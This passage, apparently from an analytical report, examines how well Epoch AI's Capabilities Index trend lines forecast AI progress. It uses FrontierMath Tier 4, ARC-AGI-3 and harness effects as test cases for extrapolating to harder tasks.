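On WeirdML, a single straight line with no acceleration predicted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change in the trend. The other three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as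 much on tasks that are harder to check.

### How the trend has done since June 2026

We can check the forecast from Epoch AI's September trend. The trend uses 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. Epoch AI extended the trend line to January 2027 and added a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model.

The forecast was almost exactly right for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. The forecast line gives 165 to 166 for September, and Astra scored 166 that month. Under the Bayesian method that Epoch AI adopted in November, Astra's score is 169, which is still inside the forecast interval.

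Claude Fable 5.2 was further from its forecast. The line predicts a score of 168 for its release date, 9 November, with an interval from about 164 to 174. The model scored 174, which is at the upper edge of the interval and about five months ahead of the trend. None of the 13 models used to fit the line was more than about two points away from it. The interval is much wider than that scatter because it also includes the uncertainty in the ECI scores.

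Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 beat the pre-Astra trend and that AI systems' contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but they call the score just one data point. The trend uses scores from the old method and Fable 5.2's score comes from the new one, but this difference is unlikely to explain the whole six-point gap.

The forecast by Ho and colleagues has been too low so far. Starting from GPT-5's capability in October 2025, their central rate gives an ECI of about 164 for November 2026, and the fastest rate in their interval gives 167. The record is Fable 5.2's 174, or about 3.66 in their units, so it has covered about 60% of the rise they expected by October 2028 in a little over a third of the time. A single unusually strong model can exaggerate the gap, and the conversion between the two scales is approximate. But Astra was also above their central forecast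 in September, before the change of method.

We can't use any of these forecasts to predict which company will be ahead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks. The trend rises 14 points a year, or only about two points in seven weeks.

### How much comes from better algorithms?

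A forecast based on causes would be more useful than a line through past records, since a forecaster could adjust it when a cause changes. Ho and colleagues took a step in this direction by separating the effect of training compute from that of better algorithms:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of a model's algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, because the models in one generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. With this k, they found that b rose by 0.297 units a year among record-setting models. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of:

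exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

By this formula, algorithms account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 units of yearly growth. The other 0.25 would require training compute to grow about 4.4-fold a year. If compute stopped growing, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, or 7 ECI points.

The estimates are very uncertain, though. Across the three Llama generations, the yearly reduction in compute ranges from a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50, and the yearly gain at fixed compute ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units. Most of this spread comes from k. Llama 2 gives a central estimate of 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different. They also directly compared pairs of older and newer models of similar capability, and got estimates from 2 to 400.

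The factor of 6 also depends on a unit of capability meaning the same thing at different levels of the scale. The value of k comes from Llama models, which score between 96 and 129 on the ECI, while the growth in b comes partly from much stronger models. The factor would be 2.4 if a unit of progress among the strongest models equaled only half a unit among the Llama models, and 34 if it equaled two. Rescaling the whole index makes no difference, because doubling every capability would double both 0.297 and 0.168.

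### Is the straight line a fact about models?

Every statement about steady or accelerating progress relies on the same assumption, that points are equally large all along the scale. According to Epoch AI, the steepness of an ECI trend means nothing by itself, but a change in steepness indicates faster or slower progress. The claim about changes in steepness is true only if the assumption holds.

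The benchmark scores provide surprisingly little evidence about how well these indices forecast future models. In the following example, the best model improves each year, and each year has its own benchmark whose difficulty equals that year's best capability. The example shows the same models and benchmarks on two scales.

| Year | Best model on scale A | Slope of that year's benchmark | Best model on scale B | Slope of that year's benchmark |
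|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 0.20 | 130 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 140 | 0.20 | 141 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.20 | 155 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 160 | 0.20 | 171 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 170 | 0.20 | 190 | 0.10 |

Progress is a steady 10 points a year on scale A, while on scale B it speeds up from 11 points in the first year to 19 in the last. Yet the two scales give expected scores that differ by at most 2.5 percentage points across all five models and all five benchmarks. The typical error in the fit by Ho and colleagues is about 10 percentage points. With enough scores, a 2.5-point difference could still be detected, but only if the logistic curve were almost exactly right, and a straight line with sharp corners fits their data about as well.

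The two scales differ because scale A assumes that newer benchmarks have slopes as steep as older ones, while scale B assumes that newer slopes are shallower, for instance because the questions cover a wider range of difficulty. The prior in Epoch AI's Bayesian fit pulls slopes towards each other, which favours scale A. A point on the ECI is therefore tied to the width of a typical benchmark, and a straight line means that leading models pass through typical benchmarks at a steady pace.

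The best argument that the index's straight-line trend is partly a product of the benchmarks comes from how tests are designed and chosen. People design new tests around what current models can't yet do, and Epoch AI prefers to add tests that models haven't saturated. If designers always make tests too hard for the best models by a similar margin, and developers then work on those tests until their models pass them, the index could rise in a straight line regardless of how the models' underlying ability changed.

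*General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions set the size of the intervals, so going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain as going from 85 to 100. It also argues that benchmarks depend heavily on the models of their time, so the 2024 speed-up in both the ECI and METR's time horizon might come from a shared measurement flaw rather than being independent confirmation. The essay contrasts the ECI's nearly straight line, which suggests steady improvement, with the exponential growth of time horizons, which suggests an explosion. Ho and colleagues' formula shows that both can describe the same models, since a constant gain in capability multiplies the time horizon by a constant factor.

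There is also a strong case that the straight line reflects how models improve. The fit doesn't use release dates, so nothing in it forces the scores into a line, and the growth rate did change in 2024. Dropping benchmarks at random changed the estimated rate only modestly. Epoch AI also built an index from a single benchmark, WeirdML, so no newer tests were added as models improved, and progress on it was still closest to a straight line. The trend fitted to models up to June predicted Astra's score in September to within about a point, which an accident of past benchmark choices wouldn't explain.

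Both answers can be partly right, because they concern different claims. There is good evidence that leading models have kept passing new benchmarks at a fairly regular pace, and that this pace roughly doubled around 2024. That is enough to forecast the ECI a few months ahead, since Epoch AI will place the next models using similar assumptions and benchmarks. It isn't enough to conclude that ability itself grew by equal amounts each year. The WeirdML result doesn't settle whether it did, because its scale also comes from a logistic curve. For the same reason, Fable 5.2's score, six points above the trend, is better evidence that the pace on benchmarks has picked up than of how much more the model can do.

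## Do the fits justify predictions about harder tasks?

Forecasting the index itself is easier than forecasting what a model will be able to do. Epoch AI's September trend line reaches an ECI of 180 around September 2027. Suppose someone asks whether a model at 180 will manage a task that every current model fails. The arithmetic is simple: put 180 and the task's difficulty into the logistic formula and read off the score. The answer is only as good as four premises:

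- The task draws on the same capability as the benchmarks in the fit.
- The forecaster knows the task's difficulty.
- The curve that relates capability to score keeps its shape beyond the data.
- The test conditions stay the same.

An index also relies on these premises for easier tasks, but there researchers can use the observed scores to correct a mistake. They have few or no such scores for a task that nobody has solved.

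### Does the task need the same capability?

Forecasts can differ widely depending on which ability a task draws on. In *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, the trend line for abstract puzzles reaches the level of human domain experts in spring 2027 and that of top performers in mid-2028. The trend line for long agent tasks passes even committees of experts by mid-2027. These dates come from six of the ten runs. The other four fit the scores equally well, but they place the leading models still below the average human on puzzles and about to pass every human group on agent tasks.

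Harder tasks may also need several abilities at once. Suppose a task has a mathematical part and an agentic part, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model has a capability of 160 in mathematics and 140 in agentic work. If its strength in mathematics makes up for its weakness in agentic work, its average capability of 150 gives it a 50% chance of success. If it has to succeed at both parts separately, its chance is 88% × 12%, or about 10%.

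The four-ability index assumes that strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in another. A model that mixed this rule with one that doesn't allow compensation converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions, which is some evidence that strengths do compensate for weaknesses on existing benchmarks. But compensation may be less common in long projects, where one bad step can ruin the result, than on today's benchmarks.

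Ho and colleagues suggest checking for separate abilities before using the capability trend to forecast a single benchmark. In such cases, they say, extrapolating that benchmark's own scores may be better. This is sensible, but it requires existing scores on that benchmark.

### Where else could the difficulty come from?

When all models score near zero on a task, a forecaster can infer little from their results except that its difficulty is far above their capabilities. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* adds human baselines to the scale of Ho and colleagues, so in principle a forecaster could use human scores instead to place the task on that scale.

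People and models find different things hard. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. Humans can solve all of them, so human results would make the benchmark look easy. Yet the best model scored 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark.

The people who build a benchmark can also misjudge it. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of FrontierMath's problems were faulty. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed 10% were faulty, to be conservative, and concluded that another 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. Epoch AI's 2026 revision, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, so some of the benchmark's apparent difficulty came from faulty questions.

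### Does the curve keep its shape?

In the comparison by Ho and colleagues, the cut-off straight line did slightly better than the logistic curve on R² (0.868 against 0.864) and typical error (9.7 against 9.9 percentage points). The logistic curve did better on AIC and BIC, two standard criteria for comparing fits. So neither is clearly the better fit to the matrix as a whole, although the two differ near 0% and 100%.

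We can compare them there with the scores that Epoch AI published in 2025 for OTIS Mock AIME, an imitation of a high-school competition. A forecaster with only the middle of the range would have seven entries averaging an ECI of 136.4 and a score of 38%, and six averaging an ECI of 139.4 and a score of 64%. Drawing each curve through these two points gives the following predictions.

| Entries | Average ECI | Logistic curve | Straight line | Actual score |
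|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with an ECI of 127–129 | 127.9 | 3% | 0% | 7% |
| Four with an ECI of 143–146 | 144.4 | 91% | 100% | 84% |
| GPT-5 at two settings | 149.8 | 99% | 100% | 89% |

The logistic curve is closer in every row, but it is still too steep on both sides of the middle. A curve fitted to all the scores would be shallower and would do better, but a real forecaster wouldn't have all of them yet. The test is also easier than a real forecast, because these scores helped determine the ECI values.

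The choice between a straight line and a logistic curve matters most to someone who needs a model to be reliable. Suppose models at 150 and 155 score 30% and 40% on some task. For a model at 160, the straight line predicts 50% and the logistic curve predicts 51%. But the straight line reaches 99% at a capability of about 184, while the logistic curve reaches it at 212. If capability rises 14 points a year, these predictions are almost two years apart.

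### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5% to 98%

In 14 months, models went from failing most problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath to solving most of them. The tier began with 50 problems chosen to be exceptionally difficult even for FrontierMath. Epoch AI says a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the field several hours.

The best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported 6.3% that month for OpenAI's o4-mini (three of 48 problems) and 0% for Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1. By October, GPT-5 Pro had solved six problems (13%) in a single run, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the problems with a corrected set of 43. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set in September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*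 (2026).

If the logistic formula is right, the log-odds of a score (the logarithm of its odds) rise in a straight line with capability. The rise from 5% to 97.6% took the log-odds from −2.94 to +3.71, an increase of about 6.6. Over the same period, the leading ECI in Epoch AI's data rose from about 147 to 166, or 19 points. Dividing 6.6 by 19 gives a slope of 0.35, well above ARC-AGI's 0.21.

This estimate is fragile because Astra missed only about one problem. The slope would be 0.31 if it had missed two and 0.52 if it had missed none. The second figure uses a score of 99.9%, which is how Epoch AI's fit records a perfect score.

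The calculation also combines results from two different models, since o4-mini had the top score but another model had the top ECI. The table therefore starts from o4-mini's own ECI in the 2025 data, 143.5, and then makes two further corrections one at a time.

| Calculation | Rise in log-odds | Rise in capability | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score and leading ECI at each date | 6.6 | 19 | 0.35 |
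| Starting from o4-mini's score and ECI | 6.4 | 22.5 | 0.28 |
| Also correcting o4-mini's score for faulty problems | 5.8 | 22.5 | 0.26 |
| Also using Astra's mathematics score | 5.8 | 26.5 | 0.22 |

**The changed question set.** Epoch AI found errors in 40% of the original Tier 4 problems. If models couldn't get credit for those, o4-mini's 6.3% was really 10.5% of what it could have achieved. This correction may be too large, because models probably got credit for some faulty problems. By the time of the earlier analysis, they had between them solved 57% of FrontierMath, and the later review found that only 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 were sound. Without credit for faulty problems, models would have had to solve nearly every sound one. The new set also has seven fewer problems, and if the missing ones were mostly hard, their removal made the benchmark easier.

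**Faster gains in mathematics.** Astra's Math-ECI was 170 in September, four points above its general score. Using the Math-ECI score instead brings the slope down almost to ARC-AGI's. But o4-mini was also unusually good at mathematics for its general level. It scored 17% on FrontierMath's easier tiers, while o3 scored 10% despite a slightly higher ECI. o4-mini's starting point should therefore be higher too, which would raise the slope again.

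A steep curve for the benchmark would mean that its problems were all about equally hard. GPT-5 Pro's results suggest that they weren't. It solved six problems in each of two runs, including four that it solved both times. If every problem had been equally hard for it, we would expect it to solve less than one problem both times, on average. Some problems were evidently much easier for it than others, which should make the curve shallower.

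The shape of the curve offers another explanation. Tier 4 scores rose by 4.9 percentage points for each point of the leading ECI, and expected scores on ARC-AGI rise by 4.7 per point between an ECI of 140 and 150, so Tier 4 isn't unusual by this measure. It only looks steep because the logistic curve requires a large gain in capability to get from 90% to 98%, and this requirement is the part of the formula with the least evidence behind it.

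### What a forecaster would have predicted for Tier 4

How well the fit placed Tier 4 can't be checked directly, because there is no published pair of difficulty figures to compare. Ho and colleagues give its 2025 difficulty only as a point on a chart, substantially above the point for VPCT, a test about physical events in pictures. Epoch AI left benchmark difficulties out of the index's first release, and its current methodology has no figure for Tier 4 either.

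The nearest substitute is *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post from before GPT-6's release that applied Epoch AI's public code to the old question set. In its fit, a score of 50% on Tier 4 corresponds to an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, which is the benchmark's difficulty. A score of 95% corresponds to 176 ± 4, which implies a slope of 0.20.

This curve predicts a score of 71% for a model at 166. On the same curve, Astra's 97.6% would have put it at about 180. The post warns that its noise assumptions are poor near the ends of the range, but the faulty problems probably matter more. If they limited scores to 60%, half of the achievable points was a raw score of 30%, which the old curve reaches at 157. A curve with that limit, matched to the old one at scores of 5% and 30%, predicts that Astra would get 88% of the achievable points. The line from the launch score to Astra's result gives a difficulty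 of about 155.

A forecaster in July 2025 had much less data. Suppose they knew only o4-mini's Tier 4 score and ECI, but correctly guessed that a model would reach an ECI of 166 by September 2026. They would have predicted a Tier 4 score of 29% using WeirdML's slope, or 88% using ARC-AGI's. These predictions are 59 points apart, and both are too low even with the correct future ECI.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

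Leading scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, from 0.5% in March to 30.2% in July, when Claude Opus 5 was tested. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported 62.7% for Astra on 3 September with its standard harness. Astra scored 99.9% that day with another harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a long task.

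The second harness raised the score by 37 percentage points, or 6.4 in log-odds. Half a year of new models had added less, 5.8, on the standard harness. At ARC-AGI's slope, a gain of 6.4 would equal 30 ECI points, or about two years of progress. That is surely an overestimate, because a score of 99.9% is on the flat part of the curve, but even the gain of 37 percentage points is far larger than the fit's typical error.

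Both scores are valid. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair score for comparing models because every model gets the same harness. A company that wants to know what it can do with Astra may learn more from the 99.9%. A forecaster therefore has to say which score they are predicting.

The rules for building the score matrix don't settle which score to enter for Astra. Ho and colleagues left out the many special agent setups for SWE-bench Verified so that a model tuned for one benchmark wouldn't get an unrepresentative capability estimate, which would suggest entering 62.7%. But when they had a model's results under several evaluation settings, they took the highest, which would suggest 99.9%.

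A score can also leave out how long the model took. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulated comparison on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. With equal time, the gap would probably be larger.

A change of harness can't explain the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%, and the formula would also have missed the rise. At 14 ECI points a year, the leading models gained about seven points between March and September. A forecaster using ARC-AGI's slope in March would have predicted 2% for September, and 50% only in early 2028. A forecaster who waited for Opus 5's 30% in July would have predicted about 38% for September, which is much closer but still 25 points too low.

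To fit the whole rise, the slope would have to be above 0.8, which would take models from 20% to 80% in about three months. It is hard to believe that the questions alone explain so steep a slope. More likely, models improved at this kind of task much faster than their index scores rose, perhaps because developers were working on it. If so, the premise that the task depends on general capability alone was wrong.

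### The case for extrapolating anyway

The strongest defence of these predictions is that they erred in the same direction, with progress on both Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 faster than the formula predicted. This agrees with Ho and colleagues' view that the fit tends to overestimate the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks. A forecaster could therefore treat the formula's date as a late estimate, which someone preparing for the effects of powerful models would rather have than no estimate.

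Refusing to extrapolate also amounts to a forecast, and often a worse one. Even the shallowest slope above implied that Tier 4 scores would more than quadruple by the time a model reached 166. Someone who looked only at the scores in July 2025, when most leading models got 0% on Tier 4, could easily have assumed that research-level mathematics was years away. Forecasts also improve quickly once scores start to rise, as the July prediction for ARC-AGI-3 shows.

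But two benchmarks are a small sample, and they are well known partly because models reached high scores on them so quickly. Benchmarks on which models stay near zero for years would show errors in the other direction, so a fair test would have to include them.

The errors may also be specific to benchmarks. A famous test with clear answers gives developers a target. Simple leakage doesn't seem to explain the early results on Tier 4, because GPT-5 Pro solved only three of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and five of the 20 it didn't. Still, developers can train models on mathematics in general. On a task that nobody is training for, progress could easily be slower than the index implies, and it would no longer be safe to assume that the estimate is too late.

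### Which predictions deserve the most trust?

The evidence is strongest for predictions about a somewhat stronger model on a benchmark with mid-range scores. The holdout tests by Ruan and colleagues support such predictions, and the OTIS predictions from the logistic curve missed by 4 to 10 points. Forecasters should still allow for differences between individual models. Epoch AI points out that its published bands describe the expected score at a given ECI, and that individual models can fall outside them. On OTIS Mock AIME, entries with an ECI between 139 and 140 scored anywhere from 53% to 74%. The ARC-AGI-3 forecast from July also shows that predictions can fail even at mid-range scores if models are improving unusually fast at that one task.

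It is reasonable to predict how a known model will do on a new benchmark after a few trial questions, but the accuracy of the prediction comes mostly from those questions. The small errors that Krumdick and colleagues achieved with 16 questions depended on question difficulties already estimated from 55 other models. Without such estimates, a model that gets eight of 16 random questions right has an estimated score of 50% with a standard error of 12.5 points. With 100 questions, the standard error falls to 5 points. A small trial can mislead on a hard benchmark, because a model that fails all 16 questions could still have a true success rate of up to about 17%.

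If every model scores near zero, the fit supports the claim that current models can't do the task reliably, but not a prediction of when they will. Repeated attempts can show which problems models are close to solving before the average score rises much. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of Tier 4 in one run and 17% across two, and 19% of the problems had been solved by at least one model at some point. If models still solve nothing after many attempts, the forecast depends almost entirely on the slope the forecaster took from other benchmarks.

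The method cannot handle tasks without a reliable answer key. Nobody can mark a research agenda or a company's strategy as right or wrong when a model produces it, so there is no score to enter in the matrix and no difficulty to estimate. Experts can grade such work, but the fit then requires grades for many models and standards that stay the same as the work improves. Without grades, a forecaster has to assume that models improve at this work in step with the benchmarks, and the scores in the matrix cannot test that assumption. Ho and colleagues say that benchmarks are far from covering all economically useful tasks, and that their own selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.
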